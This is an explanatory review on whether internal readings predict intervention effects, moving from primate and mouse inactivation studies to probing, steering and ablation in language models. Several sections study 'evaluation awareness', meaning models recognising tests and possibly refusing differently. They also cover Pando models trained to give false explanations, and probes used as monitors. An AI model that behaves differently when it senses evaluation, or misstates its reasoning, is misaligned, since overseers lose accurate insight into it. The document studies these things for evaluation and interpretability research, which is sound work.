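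Stimulus decoding worked in the mice, but here it would have rated the two areas as roughly equal, because individual neurons in both were about equally sensitive to the direction of movement.

The obvious conclusion is that VIP has no influence on the judgement, but the data also fit the two readout schemes described earlier, one giving VIP too much weight and the other too little. A simplified example shows how both can survive the same inactivation test. Suppose each area supplies an independent estimate of the direction of movement, with a variance of 1 for MSTd and 3 for VIP. If the brain gives VIP a weight of a and MSTd a weight of 1 − a, the variance of the combined estimate is

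(1 − a)² + 3a² = 1 − 2a + 4a²

This is 1 when a = 0, falls to 0.75 when a = 0.25, and returns to 1 when a = 0.5. The threshold for telling two directions apart is the square root of the variance. After inactivation, the remaining weights rescale to sum to 1, which keeps the estimate unbiased.

| | VIP weight of 0.5 | VIP weight of 0.02 |
|---|---|---|
| Both areas active | 1.00 | 0.98 |
| VIP silenced | 1.00 | 1.00 |
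| VIP half silenced | 0.88 | 0.99 |
| MSTd silenced | 1.73 | 1.73 |

With a weight of 0.5, silencing VIP removes useful information but also removes an unreliable estimate that had too much influence, and the two effects cancel. With a weight of 0.02, VIP had almost no influence, so silencing it changes little. Only partial silencing clearly distinguishes the schemes, because it should improve performance in the first and leave it almost unchanged in the second.

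Both schemes can explain the choice correlations. VIP neurons predict choices in the first because the brain reads them heavily, and in the second mainly because they share noise with MSTd. Lakshminarasimhan and colleagues consider the second much more likely because, with 1,000 neurons, the brain would use about 80% of the available information, compared with less than 1% in the first. They also acknowledge that VIP activity might only correlate with choices without contributing to them, and that a third area might supply some of the information.

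Feedback is another possible source of the choice signals. *Decoupled choice-driven and stimulus-related activity in parietal neurons* separated sensory from decision signals in MSTd and VIP, and warns that choice probabilities may arise from top-down signals. Lakshminarasimhan and colleagues argue that simple feedback of the decision would pull choice correlations towards the optimal values, so it can't explain why those in VIP are so much higher.

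Electrical stimulation provides some evidence for the second scheme. According to the review *Vestibular System and Self-Motion*, stimulating MSTd affected judgements based on visual motion, but stimulating VIP did not. If the brain relied heavily on VIP, stimulating it should have biased the judgements, unless the stimulation activated neurons with opposing preferences. The question may still be open, because *A Causal Role of Area hMST for Self-Motion Perception in Humans* cites an earlier study that supported a causal role for VIP.

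Even for MSTd, the size of the effect depends on the task. Another review, *Cortical vestibular-visual interactions and cross-modal plasticity*, concludes that stimulating or inactivating the area affects judgements of self-motion strongly when they are based on vision and more weakly when they are based on the inner ear.

### An effect that disappeared within hours

LIP, the area that links sensation to eye movements, seemed to be an even clearer case of activity that correlates strongly with decisions but that the brain does not use to make them. In *Dissociated functional significance of decision-related activity in the primate dorsal stream*, Katz, Yates and colleagues (2016) trained two monkeys to judge the direction of a moving pattern and report it by looking at one of two targets. LIP neurons gradually raised or lowered their firing as evidence accumulated, as a decision process might.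 Their choice probability averaged 0.70, compared with 0.54 for neurons in the motion area MT.

The researchers then injected each area with muscimol, a drug that silences neurons. Over six sessions, silencing MT reduced the monkeys' sensitivity to motion by 68.5%. Performance recovered when the researchers moved the pattern to a part of the visual field that the silenced neurons did not cover, which ruled out a general loss of alertness. Over 21 sessions, silencing LIP reduced sensitivity by 3.7%, a change they could not distinguish from zero, and did not bias the choices. As in the heading task, the area with the stronger choice signals was apparently not needed to perform the task.

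Electrodes confirmed that the LIP injections had silenced the neurons. The injections also affected behaviour in a separate task, where the monkeys could choose either of two remembered targets and chose those on the affected side 8.88% less often. Katz and colleagues looked for compensation but found no sign of it in performance within or across sessions. Putting both targets on the affected side, to limit help from the other hemisphere, did not reveal a clear deficit either. They concluded that LIP's decision signals did not appear critical for the judgement, but allowed that other areas might perform the same function in parallel.

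LIP's role in free choices also depends on whether the animal chooses with its eyes or its hand. *Lateral intraparietal area (LIP) is largely effector-specific in free-choice decisions* (Christopoulos, Kagan and Andersen, 2018) describes silencing LIP in two monkeys that chose targets with either their eyes or a joystick. Choices of targets on the affected side fell by 23% to 36% for eye movements but only 11% to 12% for hand movements.

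Six years after the study by Katz and colleagues, *Deficits in decision-making induced by parietal cortex inactivation are compensated* (Jeurissen, Shushruth and colleagues, 2022) did find that silencing LIP affected perceptual decisions. Two monkeys judged the direction of moving dots, and two others judged which of two targets had appeared first. The researchers mapped the part of LIP that stays active while a monkey plans an eye movement, then silenced about 1.5 times as much tissue as earlier studies had. They used muscimol in three animals and, in the fourth, a drug that acts on a receptor they had added to the neurons.

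In the first 100 trials after the first inactivation, all four monkeys chose the target on the affected side less often. This bias shrank over the next few hundred trials and was almost gone by trial 500. In the three monkeys that received muscimol, it was also weaker in later sessions. Recordings showed that the inactivated neurons stayed silent throughout each session, so the bias didn't shrink because they had recovered. In a simple test at the end of a session, two of the monkeys still strongly preferred a treat on the unaffected side. Other neurons had apparently taken over the silenced neurons' role in the trained decisions, although Jeurissen and colleagues couldn't tell whether these were in the rest of LIP, the other hemisphere or another area.

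Averaging over a session can hide an effect of this kind. Suppose inactivation initially lowers choices on one side by 20 percentage points and the effect declines steadily to zero over 500 trials. Over a session of 1,500 trials, the average reduction is only 3.3 points. But averaging can't fully explain the 2016 result, because Katz and colleagues did look for changes within sessions. Jeurissen and colleagues suspect that the earlier injections silenced only some of the relevant neurons, which would have weakened the effect and sped up compensation. They also suggest that the conspicuous motion in the earlier task gave the monkeys less reason to accumulate evidence over time.

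A null result from an intervention can therefore mislead as much as a correlation can. It shows that the system can manage without the signal under the conditions tested, but the system may still have used the signal before the intervention. This matters for judging observational tests, because a test that identified LIP as used would have looked wrong in 2016 and right in 2022. Positive results can also mislead, because silencing one area can disrupt others connected to it. Jeurissen and colleagues cite earlier work in which inactivation impaired a behaviour that did not depend on the silenced tissue.

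### Choice signals that remain after silencing

In *Distinct sources of decision-related signals in visual cortex*, Hou, Laamerad and colleagues (2026) used inactivation to find out which part of a choice signal could be causal. They recorded local field potentials, voltage fluctuations produced by many cells together, in MT in two monkeys and V4 in two others. These fluctuations continue after muscimol stops the local neurons from firing, partly because signals still arrive from elsewhere, so the researchers could measure choice probability both before and during inactivation. Inactivating either area impaired the monkeys' performance.

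| Frequency band | Choice probability before | Choice probability during inactivation |
|---|---|---|
| High gamma (70–150 Hz) | 0.521 | 0.501 |
| Low gamma (30–70 Hz) | 0.526 | 0.521 |

The high-gamma choice signal fell to chance when the neurons stopped firing, which is consistent with it contributing to the decision. The low-gamma signal hardly changed. Silent neurons can't pass it on, so Hou and colleagues interpret it as a part of choice probability that doesn't cause the behaviour. The input that produces the low-gamma signal might still affect the decision by another route.

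Before inactivation, the two bands had nearly the same choice probability, so its size did not indicate which band depended on local firing. Timing would not have distinguished them either, because the signals overlapped. This weakens the case for treating early choice signals as causes and late ones as feedback. The bands differed in frequency, but researchers established what each one meant only by silencing the neurons.

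### Widespread signals and changing strategies

The mouse results make it unclear how much we can learn from a correlate that most of the brain carries. Meshulam and colleagues recorded 621,733 units, 75,708 of them clearly single neurons, from 279 brain areas while mice performed a similar wheel-turning task. Activity related to the coming movement appeared almost everywhere, and responses to reward were also widespread. Fewer areas carried information about the visual stimulus.

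A signal found in almost every brain area does little to show which areas affect a choice. Suppose one area in ten affects the choice, and movement signals appear in 95% of those areas and 90% of the others. Finding a movement signal then raises the probability that an area affects the choice from 10% to about 10.5%. If stimulus signals appear in 80% of the areas that affect the choice and 10% of the others, finding one raises the probability to 47%. This may partly explain why stimulus decoding predicted the effects of inactivation in mice and movement decoding did not.

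The effect of silencing an area can also reverse when the animal changes its strategy. In a November preprint, *Strategy-dependent causal relationships between large-scale cortical activity and perceptual decisions*, Mohammadi, Pillow and colleagues (2026) analysed imaging and inactivation data from 54 mice that had to accumulate sensory evidence. Their statistical model assumes that an animal switches between hidden states, each with its own rule for turning evidence into choices. The model identified one state in which the mice were engaged and followed the stimulus, and two in which they strongly favoured one side.

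Inactivation tended to increase the mice's side bias when they were engaged and to reduce it when they were already biased. In the engaged state, inactivating frontal areas had the largest effect. Frontal activity also encoded choices better in the engaged state than in the biased states, so both the recordings and the inactivations suggested that these areas had a special role when the mice followed the evidence.

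Pooling trials across states could hide such effects. If inactivation raises side bias by 10 points on half the trials and lowers it by 10 points on the other half, the average change is zero, even though the area affects behaviour on every trial. Pooled recordings have a similar problem, because an area may predict choices under one strategy but not another. Researchers can fit this type of model using only the stimuli and the animal's choices, so they can sort trials by strategy even when they cannot intervene.

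## How readings compared with interventions in AI models

Researchers can edit one direction in a language model's activations and leave the rest unchanged, which they can't do by inactivating part of a brain. This lets them compare what they read from a direction with what happens when they change it. They can also easily repeat the comparison for dozens of behaviours to find out which measurements of unedited activations predict the effect of an edit.

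### Amnesic probing

Probe accuracy was a poor guide to how much removing a property would harm a model's predictions. In *Amnesic Probing*, Elazar, Ravfogel and colleagues (2021) trained a linear classifier to predict a property of each word, such as its part of speech, from BERT's activations. They removed the directions the classifier relied on, trained a new classifier on the remaining activations, and repeated this until no classifier did better than guessing the most common label. They then measured how much worse BERT predicted missing words from the edited activations than from activations with the same number of random directions removed.

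The accuracy of the original probes on a property did not track how much removing that property damaged BERT's predictions. Probes could tell where phrases began and ended, but removing that information hardly affected the predictions, while removing part-of-speech information damaged them badly. Part of this difference may come from the size of the edits, because removing a property with many labels requires removing many more directions. The random control removes the same number of directions but does not match the variance along them.

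### Separation and agreement as predictors of steering

Accuracy also reaches its ceiling too easily to rank directions that all decode well. Studies of steering in 2025 and 2026 used graded measures instead. One is the discriminability index, d′, which compares the gap between two groups of projections with their spread:

d′ = |m₁ − m₀| / √((σ₁² + σ₀²) / 2)

Here m₁ and m₀ are the average projections with and without the concept, and σ₁² and σ₀² are the variances. In the two-unit layer described at the start, the averages were 4.8 and −0.2, so d′ is 2.5 if each group has a standard deviation of 2, and 1 if each has a standard deviation of 5. For normally distributed projections, these values correspond to AUROCs of 0.96 and 0.76.

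The second measure needs paired examples. If Δᵢ is the difference between the two activations in pair i, and s is the average of all n differences, then

agreement = (1/n) Σᵢ cos(Δᵢ, s)

The differences (3, 4) and (4, 3) each have an agreement of 0.99 with their average. The differences (5, 0) and (−3, 4) each have an agreement of only 0.45 with their average, so the average describes neither difference well.

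Braun, Eickhoff and colleagues (2025), in *Understanding (Un)reliability of Steering Vectors in Language Models*, tested both measures on Llama-2-7B-Chat, using 36 multiple-choice datasets about an assistant's personality, its political and ethical attitudes and potentially dangerous behaviours. They fitted a steering vector, s, to 250 pairs of prompts. Both prompts in a pair contained the same question, but one ended with the answer that matched the behaviour and the other with the alternative answer. They then added s to the model's activations while the model answered 500 new questions. They measured steering success as the change in the model's preference for the matching answer, calculating preference as the difference between the two answers' logits (the scores a model gives to possible next tokens).

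Steering moved about a third of the answers the wrong way, with the share ranging from 3% to 50% across datasets. In datasets with a higher d′ or higher agreement, steering had larger average effects and moved fewer answers the wrong way. *Understanding Unreliability of Steering Vectors in Language Models* (Braun, 2025), a longer thesis on the same experiments, reports that both relationships were statistically significant.

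The size of the effect depends partly on the method. All four differences in the example above have length 5, but the average of the first two has length 4.95 and the average of the second two has length 2.24. Because the experimenters added the average at its full length, a dataset with high agreement would be steered more strongly even if the model were equally sensitive to both directions. The most steerable datasets also started with larger activation differences. The share of answers moved the wrong way is better evidence, because lengthening a vector normally doesn't change which way it moves the answers.

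Braun also fitted logistic regression and linear discriminant directions. These separated the two groups completely even for a behaviour that barely responded to steering, while projections onto the difference of means overlapped. The complete separation is less surprising because the projections came from the same 1,000 activations used for fitting, and a linear boundary in 4,096 dimensions can usually separate 1,000 points regardless of their labels.

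Bhattarai and Alhanai (2026), in *Signatures of Steerability in Activation Space of Language Models*, extended the comparison to six models from the Qwen, Gemma and Llama families and 38 datasets, of which 26 concerned personas, 7 safety and 5 truthfulness. Instead of d′, they used a signal-to-noise ratio:

SNR = ‖μ₁ − μ₀‖² / (total variance of group 1 + total variance of group 0)

The SNR's denominator adds up the variance in every dimension, whereas d′ uses only the variance along the fitted direction. In the example with a gap of 5 and a variance of 4 in each group, the SNR is 25/8 = 3.1 if the activations vary in no other direction. If each group also has a variance of 1 in 100 other directions, the SNR falls to 25/208 = 0.12, while d′ stays at 2.5.

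Their measure of steerability was how steeply the preference for the target answer rose as they increased the multiplier on the steering vector. The table gives its correlations with four readings, across all combinations of dataset and layer:

| Reading | Range across the six models | All models, dataset held fixed | All models, layer held fixed |
|---|---|---|---|
| SNR | 0.69 to 0.82 | 0.74 | 0.74 |
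| Agreement | 0.63 to 0.82 | 0.65 | 0.68 |
| Manifold capacity | 0.47 to 0.76 | 0.47 | 0.60 |
| Intrinsic dimension | 0.16 to 0.39 | 0.33 | 0.07 |

Manifold capacity reflects how few dimensions can keep the two groups linearly separable, and intrinsic dimension estimates how many dimensions the activation differences occupy. Neither improved on the simpler measures. Across all models, SNR correlated with steerability at 0.76, so it accounted for about 58% of the variance.

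To find out why, Bhattarai and Alhanai built artificial activations from a known concept direction plus other features acting as noise. SNR had a rank correlation of 0.91 with how closely the fitted direction matched the true one, and almost no correlation with how much the features overlapped. A high SNR therefore seems to indicate a well-fitted direction. The artificial data included no later layers or behaviour, so SNR would be equally high for a concept that nothing downstream uses.

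The real datasets don't settle that either. Their directions separate giving one answer from giving the other, so the concept is almost the same as the behaviour. An evaluator with an evaluation-awareness direction wants to know whether recognising a test affects a separate behaviour, such as refusing. Nobody has shown that d′ or SNR predicts the effect of steering in such cases. A low value is still useful, because it means that a later failure to predict behaviour may come from how the direction was fitted.

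### Crowded features

Khan, Channawar and colleagues (2026), in *Look Before You Steer*, looked for predictors of steering effects among the features of sparse autoencoders, which are networks that rebuild activations from learned directions. For each feature, they found the smallest steering coefficient that raised a model's refusal rate by 10 percentage points on 100 safety-related prompts. They compared this coefficient with the feature's crowding, the average cosine similarity between its direction and those of its 50 nearest neighbours.

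Crowded features tended to need smaller coefficients. In Gemma-2-9B, the rank correlation between crowding and the coefficient was −0.546 at layer 20 and −0.327 at layer 36. In Llama-3.1-8B, it was about −0.2 at both layers tested. The relationship disappeared at the deepest layer tested in Gemma-2-2B, and it was near zero in Qwen3-8B among the features that reached the threshold. Crowding helped rank features by the coefficient they needed but hardly predicted its size. Khan and colleagues had also already selected the features with an intervention test, discarding any that did not change the output when held at a fixed value.

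The proposed explanation for this result is spillover. If two directions have a cosine similarity of 0.2, adding 5 units of one also moves the projection onto the other by 1. Steering a feature with many refusal-related neighbours can therefore increase refusals through those neighbours. In the 9B model, the neighbours of easily steered features were about 3.4 times as closely aligned with the average refusal direction as those of hard-to-steer features. So an easily steered feature may contribute little to refusal when the model runs normally.

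Co-activation (how strongly a feature's activity correlates with that of other features) added little. This matters to an investigator with a log because co-activation is calculated from recorded activity, while crowding is calculated from the autoencoder's weights. But the test was weak because, at layer 20 of the 9B model, 59 of 75 features never became active on the 99 reference prompts, so their co-activation was zero by construction. Among the other 16, co-activation had no significant relationship with the coefficient. A larger log might give a different result.

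The two 2026 studies measured different things, so their results don't conflict. Separation is how cleanly a direction fits the recorded examples, while crowding is what else changes when someone shifts the activations along it.

### Two mismatches in multimodal models

*Emergent Vision-Shaped Thinking in Text-Only Reasoning through Multimodal Training* compares probes with ablation in several models trained on text and images. The ablation removes the direction that separates the two. All the test questions were text. Some asked whether a series of movements led back to the starting point, and others asked for the value of a logical expression. The researchers checked whether ablation lowered accuracy more on the spatial questions than on the logical ones.

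In Chameleon-7B, the full-activation probe reached its ceiling at every layer, but ablation had its largest effect at layer 5, where it lowered accuracy on the spatial questions by 27.6 percentage points and raised accuracy on the logical ones by 5.6. Ablation at layers 0 to 4 lowered spatial accuracy by at most 6 points, and ablation at layer 20 did not lower it.

The probe could not single out a layer because its task, telling the two kinds of question apart, was too easy. One set contains words like "left" and "forward" and the other contains words like "True" and "and", so vocabulary alone distinguishes them. The projection onto the ablated direction was slightly more informative. It separated the questions well through layer 15 and poorly after that, which excluded the late layers. But it was hardly better than projections onto random directions, and it could not have singled out layer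 5.

BAGEL, a model that interprets and generates images, showed the opposite mismatch. The two kinds of image input reach its language layers by separate paths, and the researchers fitted one direction to each path. Projections onto the image-understanding direction separated spatial from logical questions with up to 74% accuracy, with the best results in the last three layers. Removing part of that direction did not selectively damage spatial reasoning. Accuracy fell by 7.3 points more on the logical questions than on the spatial ones, a difference that was not statistically significant. Removing 16 directions from the same path also did not selectively damage spatial reasoning, but it did lower accuracy on both kinds of question, by 32.3 points on the logical ones and 19.7 on the spatial ones.

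The result was more extreme in Qwen3-VL-8B. Random directions at layer 8 identified the kind of question with 82.5% accuracy on average, while the text–image direction was only 54% accurate, so an investigator who ranked directions by decoding accuracy would have discarded it. Yet ablating it hurt performance on a spatial task far more than ablating any of 100 random directions.

These mismatches partly reflect a difference between what the probes decoded and what the ablations tested. The probes distinguished navigation questions from logic questions, which is different from representing a position. The researchers therefore also trained probes on the navigation questions alone to predict whether the route ended ahead of or behind the start. In Emu3, such a probe was right 90.4% of the time, but the model answered only 12% to 18% of the navigation questions correctly. The researchers conclude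 that Emu3 has the information but fails to use it.

That conclusion is too strong. The probe covered only routes that ended ahead of or behind the start, so the correct answer to whether the route returned to the start was always no. Knowing which side a route ended on could not help the model choose an answer. The probe also worked best at the earliest layer, which suggests that it relied on surface cues rather than on a position the model had worked out.

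### Predicting decisions with internal readings

A reading can also be useful without identifying a direction, if it helps an evaluator predict what a model will do next. *Pando* (Zhong, Muhamed and colleagues, 2026) tested this with 720 fine-tuned versions of Gemma-2-2B. Each had learned a hidden rule for answering a yes-or-no question from a description with ten fields, for example whether to buy a car given its colour, horsepower and other details. The rule depended on one to four of the fields and ignored the rest, which were still in the prompt and so available to the model.

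An evaluator, itself a language model, saw ten descriptions with the model's answers and tried to work out the rule. A second language model applied the proposed rule to 90 new descriptions. Some evaluators also received the output of one interpretability tool for the same ten descriptions. Zhong and colleagues trained some models to explain their decisions truthfully, some to give a false explanation and some to give none. The table shows the percentage of new decisions that the evaluators predicted correctly:

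| Information beyond the ten examples | No explanation trained | Truthful | False |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 75.0 | 73.0 | 75.0 |
| The model's own explanation | 76.4 | 81.8 | 73.1 |
| Gradients | 77.9 | 75.8 | 77.6 |
| Relevance patching | 79.7 | 79.4 | 78.7 |
| Logit lens | 74.6 | 72.8 | 75.5 |
| Autoencoder features | 74.9 | 72.0 | 74.9 |
| Circuit tracing | 73.3 | 70.7 | 75.5 |

Relevance patching, a refined gradient method, improved predictions by 3.7 to 6.4 points, while ordinary gradients improved them by 2.6 to 2.9. The logit lens, which converts each layer's activation into scores for possible next tokens, made no reliable difference. Autoencoder features and circuit tracing, which follows contributions from feature to feature, made no reliable difference either.

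The logit lens mostly showed which fields the model had read about, while gradients showed which of those fields affected the answer. For five of the fields, whether a field belonged to the rule explained about 56% of the variance in relevance-patching scores beyond what the field's name and value explained. For the logit lens, that figure was 2%, while the field's name explained 47%.

This is discouraging for an investigator who has only activations, because both successful methods need gradients. But it doesn't directly test the methods in the earlier sections. No evaluator fitted a direction to each field and checked whether it predicted the model's answers, and ten examples would have been too few to do so. Zhong and colleagues also had an AI agent spend about 25 hours searching for better methods. The agent tried and discarded hidden states and attention weights, and its best method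 was only one or two points more accurate than relevance patching.

Access to internals helped most when there were few examples. With three examples, relevance patching added about 10 points for the models that gave false explanations or none. With ten examples and rules that used four fields, it added only 3.6 points. It was still much better at identifying the right fields, but that does not reveal the thresholds at which those fields change the answer.

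### Edited activations outside the natural range

All these comparisons treat the intervention's result as correct, but an edit can put a model into a state that no prompt would produce. In the earlier example, a unit responds only when the projection exceeds 10, and real prompts give projections between 0 and 6. Adding 8 to a projection of 5 brings it to 13, and the unit outputs 3. Steering then changes behaviour through a computation that never happens on real prompts. Someone with only a log would find no such effect, and would be right about how the model normally works.

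Strong steering can also break a model's output. Khan and colleagues found that about 24% of replies at layer 20 were degenerate, such as those repeating a single token, and excluded them from the refusal rate. In the smaller Gemma model, activations were about 2.5 times as long at layer 24 as at layer 22. The researchers scaled their steering to activation length, and replies at layer 24 collapsed.

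Ablation can be just as unnatural, because a projection of zero is not always a neutral value. If real projections range from 9 to 11, ablation subtracts about 10 from every activation, even though the signal varies by only 1 in either direction. Replacing each projection with the average, 10, would remove the signal and keep the constant part.

Ablating BAGEL's image-generation direction lowered accuracy on spatial questions by 16.8 points more than on logical ones, which the researchers take as evidence that the model uses the direction. In the layers they edited, the direction accounted for roughly half of the activations' squared length, but only 0.4% to 3.2% after they subtracted the average activation. Most of what the ablation removed was therefore the same on every prompt. The ablation also lowered accuracy on a set of mathematical word problems by 53.6 points, so its effect was not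 specific to spatial reasoning.

Ablation lowered Chameleon's accuracy on two-choice spatial questions from 42% to about 14%. A model that had only lost track of position should still get about half right by guessing. The ablated model must often have failed to give a valid answer or systematically picked the wrong one, which losing spatial information alone would not cause.

An edit can be unnatural even if it keeps each value within its usual range. In another test on Chameleon, the researchers ablated the direction at layer 5 and then added a constant amount of it back at layer 6. Adding half a standard deviation recovered 8 of the 13.2 points of accuracy lost in that run, although random directions recovered almost as much on average. Adding a full standard deviation reduced accuracy to zero. Many individual tokens have projections that far from the average, but no real prompt shifts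 every token by the same amount.

### Directions that steer and directions the model uses

A direction can steer a model because it overlaps with another direction that the model uses. Suppose refusal depends only on the activation's projection onto a direction u, and another direction v has a cosine similarity of 0.5 with u. Adding 4 units of v raises the projection onto u by 2, so refusals increase whatever concept v represents. Any other direction with the same similarity to u would steer equally well, even one perpendicular to v.

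This may be why Braun and colleagues could steer the same behaviour with very different vectors. They fitted vectors using seven kinds of prompt, some with instructions or worked examples. Two vectors for the same behaviour could have a cosine similarity as low as 0.07, yet none of the seven kinds was clearly more effective than the rest. Steering successfully with one of these vectors therefore does not show that the model relies on that direction.

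A better test of ordinary use gives the model values that occur naturally. Emneby's group did this by swapping the birth-year component between prompts about two people. Each swapped value came from a real prompt, although its combination with the rest of the activation may still be unusual. Logged readings can be used to find the range of natural values and check whether behaviour changes within it. In the study by Heidari and colleagues, steering made models mention evaluation more often, but the projection barely predicted such mentions across real prompts. This would be expected if the direction could steer the models but did not normally govern what they wrote, though it could also happen if the natural variation was too small or too noisy to show an effect.

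It is also a mistake to conclude that a model doesn't use a direction because steering along it failed. Steering largely failed for Jayabahu's truth direction and the robot's progress direction. In Chameleon, removing the text–image direction hurt spatial reasoning, but neither adding a constant amount of it nor amplifying it on every token improved accuracy. If the model uses that direction, its accuracy depends on having the right amount at each token, which a uniform change cannot supply.

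## Reaching and wording a verdict

No single reading reliably predicted the results of interventions, in brains or in AI models. An investigator therefore has to combine several tests and make the strongest claim they support together.

### Claims in order of strength

| Claim | Evidence required | Result that would defeat it |
|---|---|---|
| Decodable here | On new prompts in new wordings, the probe clearly beats control tasks, matched control directions and simple features such as length | The probe does no better than these baselines |
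| Decodable under changed inputs | The frozen probe follows the concept when edits set it against its likely correlates | The projection follows a correlate instead |
| Predictive of behaviour beyond measured correlates | Among matched prompts, the projection predicts behaviour after adjustment for the correlates, and does so better than control directions | The relationship disappears after adjustment or on new prompts, or control directions predict as well |
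| Consistent with use under stated assumptions | Different kinds of edit change behaviour in the same proportion to the projection, and only an implausibly strong hidden common cause could explain the results | An edit moves the projection but not the behaviour, or two edits give different ratios |
| Shown to be used | Changing the signal alone, within its natural range, changes behaviour more than equal changes along control directions | Changes along control directions have as much effect |

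A direction can affect behaviour even if it doesn't follow the concept it was named for. If a direction for test-like prompts turns out to follow exam layout, the model may still respond to layout. The investigator should then rename the direction and test the new description.

Testing on new wordings matters even for the weakest claim. *A Probe Direction Is a Property of Its Prompt* (Noël, 2026) fitted directions for evaluation awareness in ten small open models. Six phrasings presented a task as a test and six presented it as ordinary use, which gave 36 pairs. Directions fitted with the same pair on separate halves of the tasks had a cosine similarity of 0.9995, but directions from different pairs averaged 0.37. Comparing directions fitted on two halves of the data is therefore a weak check unless the halves also differ in wording.

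Evidence that a concept can still be decoded when the inputs change can also be flawed. In *Is Evaluation Awareness Just Format Sensitivity?*, a standard probe labelled none of the casually worded evaluation prompts as evaluation. A probe trained on all four combinations of format and context labelled all of them correctly and cut the error on benchmark-style deployment prompts from 94.5% to 7.2%. But the casual evaluation prompts all came from one dialogue dataset, so the second probe may have learned to recognise that dataset.

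A direction's failure to predict behaviour is evidence against use only if the behaviour varies enough. In Heidari and colleagues' study, at least 93.9% of each model's replies showed no awareness of being evaluated. If 5% of replies show a behaviour, even a signal that ranks all of them above the rest has a rank correlation of only about 0.38 with that behaviour. The highest correlation they found, 0.188, is therefore less negligible than it looks, although the best random direction in the same model reached 0.134.

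### Counting shared evidence once

Epidemiologists often have to judge causes without running experiments. In *Triangulation in aetiological epidemiology*, Lawlor, Tilling and Davey Smith (2017) recommend comparing approaches whose main sources of bias are unrelated, because they are unlikely to reach the same wrong answer. They don't count applying several statistical methods to one dataset as triangulation, because the same unmeasured causes would bias every result.

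Different study designs can also share a bias. Lawlor and colleagues describe estimating the effect of LDL cholesterol on heart disease from trials of statins, which lower LDL, and from genetic variants that act on the same pathway as statins. If statins also affect the heart by changing other fats in the blood, the variants probably do too, and both estimates will be wrong in the same way. Two edits that announce a test in different words have the same problem if any announcement makes a model more cautious through a bypass path.

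Suppose a test has an 80% chance of a positive result if the model uses the direction and a 20% chance if it doesn't. A positive result multiplies the odds of use by 4. Three independent positive results multiply them by 64, which would raise an initial probability of 20% to 94%. If the three tests always give the same result, three positives multiply the odds by only 4, and the probability rises to 50%. Dependence between tests also limits formal methods for combining p-values. One such method, evidence factors, requires analyses that do not share sources of bias (*Robust Weighted Triangulation of Causal Effects Under Model Uncertainty*, 2026).

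More data of the same kind doesn't remove a bias that all the data share. Noël estimated how reliably evaluation-awareness scores rank four Qwen models, on a scale from 0 to 1. With one pair of wordings, reliability was 0.018. Unlimited tasks would raise it only to 0.021, while unlimited wordings would raise it to 0.54.

Investigators can reduce double counting by writing down, for each test, the hidden cause most likely to produce a false positive. Tests with the same likely cause should count as roughly one piece of evidence. Investigators should ideally make this list before running the tests, since *A guide for planning triangulation studies to investigate complex causal questions* describes triangulation as mainly choosing complementary approaches in advance.

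Lawlor and colleagues particularly value approaches with biases in opposite directions. If an official tone might raise both the projection and refusals, an evaluator can write tests in a casual tone and genuine requests in an official one. If the model still refuses the tests more often, tone can't explain the difference.

### A constructed assessment

In this invented case, an evaluator has a direction for test-like prompts, fitted at layer 30 of a language model, and wants to know whether the model uses it to decide whether to refuse borderline requests. The evaluator can choose prompts, read activations at the last token of each prompt, and run the final model and four earlier checkpoints, but can't edit activations. Every test measures refusal from the log-probabilities of the reply's first word.

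The evaluator measures projections in standard deviations and reports the effects of edits relative to paraphrases:

| Test | Result | Did official tone vary too? |
|---|---|---|
| Decoding on new prompts in new wordings | AUROC of 0.93, or 0.81 when format conflicts with test status | Yes |
| Rewordings of the same request | Standardised coefficient for refusal of 0.15 (standard error 0.03) after adjustment for length, topic and harmfulness | Yes |
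| Control directions on the same rewordings | 4 of 200 predict refusal as well as the direction does (p = 0.025) | Yes |
| First edit: announce a test | Projection rises by 2.0 and log-odds of refusal by 1.0 | Yes |
| Second edit: make the scenario implausible | Projection rises by 1.2 and log-odds of refusal do not change (95% interval −0.2 to 0.2) | No |
| Checkpoints | Changes in the projection gap and in the refusal gap correlate at 0.7 | Yes |

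All the results except the second edit favour use, but several of them add little evidence. Successful decoding doesn't show that the model uses the direction. The control directions make chance a less likely explanation for the result on rewordings, but they were tested on the same prompts, so they aren't a separate test of use. The checkpoints provide only four changes, so a correlation across them must exceed 0.95 to be significant at the 5% level.

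The remaining evidence comes from the rewordings and the announcement, which may share a hidden cause. Announcements of tests tend to sound official, and so do some of the rewordings. An official tone might raise the projection and separately make the model more cautious. A hidden cause that correlates at about 0.4 with both the projection and refusal would be enough to explain the coefficient of 0.15. The evaluator could adjust for tone using a second model's ratings of each prompt, but imperfect ratings would remove only part of its influence.

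The second edit deserves more weight because it changed the projection without changing the tone. The announced ratio was 0.5, so if refusal depends on the projection at that rate, the implausible scenarios should have raised the log-odds by 1.2 × 0.5 = 0.6, but the upper end of the interval is only 0.2.

This still doesn't show that the model ignores the direction. The model might treat an implausible scenario as fiction and refuse less often for that reason, which could cancel an effect of the projection. To check, the evaluator could put the same requests into openly fictional stories that leave the projection unchanged. If the log-odds fall by about 0.6, cancellation becomes a serious possibility. Without that result, the evaluator should stop at the claim that the direction predicts behaviour beyond measured correlates. The verdict might read:

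"At layer 30 of this model, the direction separates tests from genuine requests even when their formats conflict. It also predicts refusal across rewordings of the same request, after adjustment for length, topic and harmfulness. These results do not establish that the model uses the direction when deciding whether to refuse. Implausible scenarios raised the projection without raising refusals, and an official tone could explain the results that suggested use."

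The first sentence gives the layer, the behaviour and the correlates that the evaluator adjusted for. The second gives the result that disagreed and the main alternative explanation. Together they cover much of Joshi and colleagues' checklist, in which authors state what they measured, which alternatives they did not rule out and where the result applies.

In the verdict, it is clearer to write that a concept "can be decoded from" a layer than that the layer "encodes" it, because readers disagree about what "encodes" means. Even Joshi and colleagues give "X encodes Y" as an example of an associational claim in their checklist, but count "encodes" as the strongest kind of claim in their scheme for scoring papers. Adding "may" doesn't solve this, since they score "may encode" at the same level.

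### When use matters

A monitor may need only stable decoding. Suppose the evaluator wants to flag prompts that the model represents as artificial, so that a colleague can rewrite them. The direction is useful if it flags the right prompts, whether or not it affects refusals. Joshi and colleagues cite Kramár and colleagues' 2026 study of probes for monitoring a production system as an example of careful wording, because its claims are about how well the probes perform, not how the model works.

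A direction's stability should be tested separately after each round of training. In the two Olmo models that Heidari and colleagues followed through training, the cosine similarity between the directions before and after supervised fine-tuning was 0.72 for one model and 0.83 for the other. Directions from later stages had similarities of at least 0.998 with the one fitted just after fine-tuning. A monitor fitted to either base model would therefore have needed refitting after fine-tuning, while one fitted after fine-tuning might have kept working, though its threshold might still have needed adjustment.

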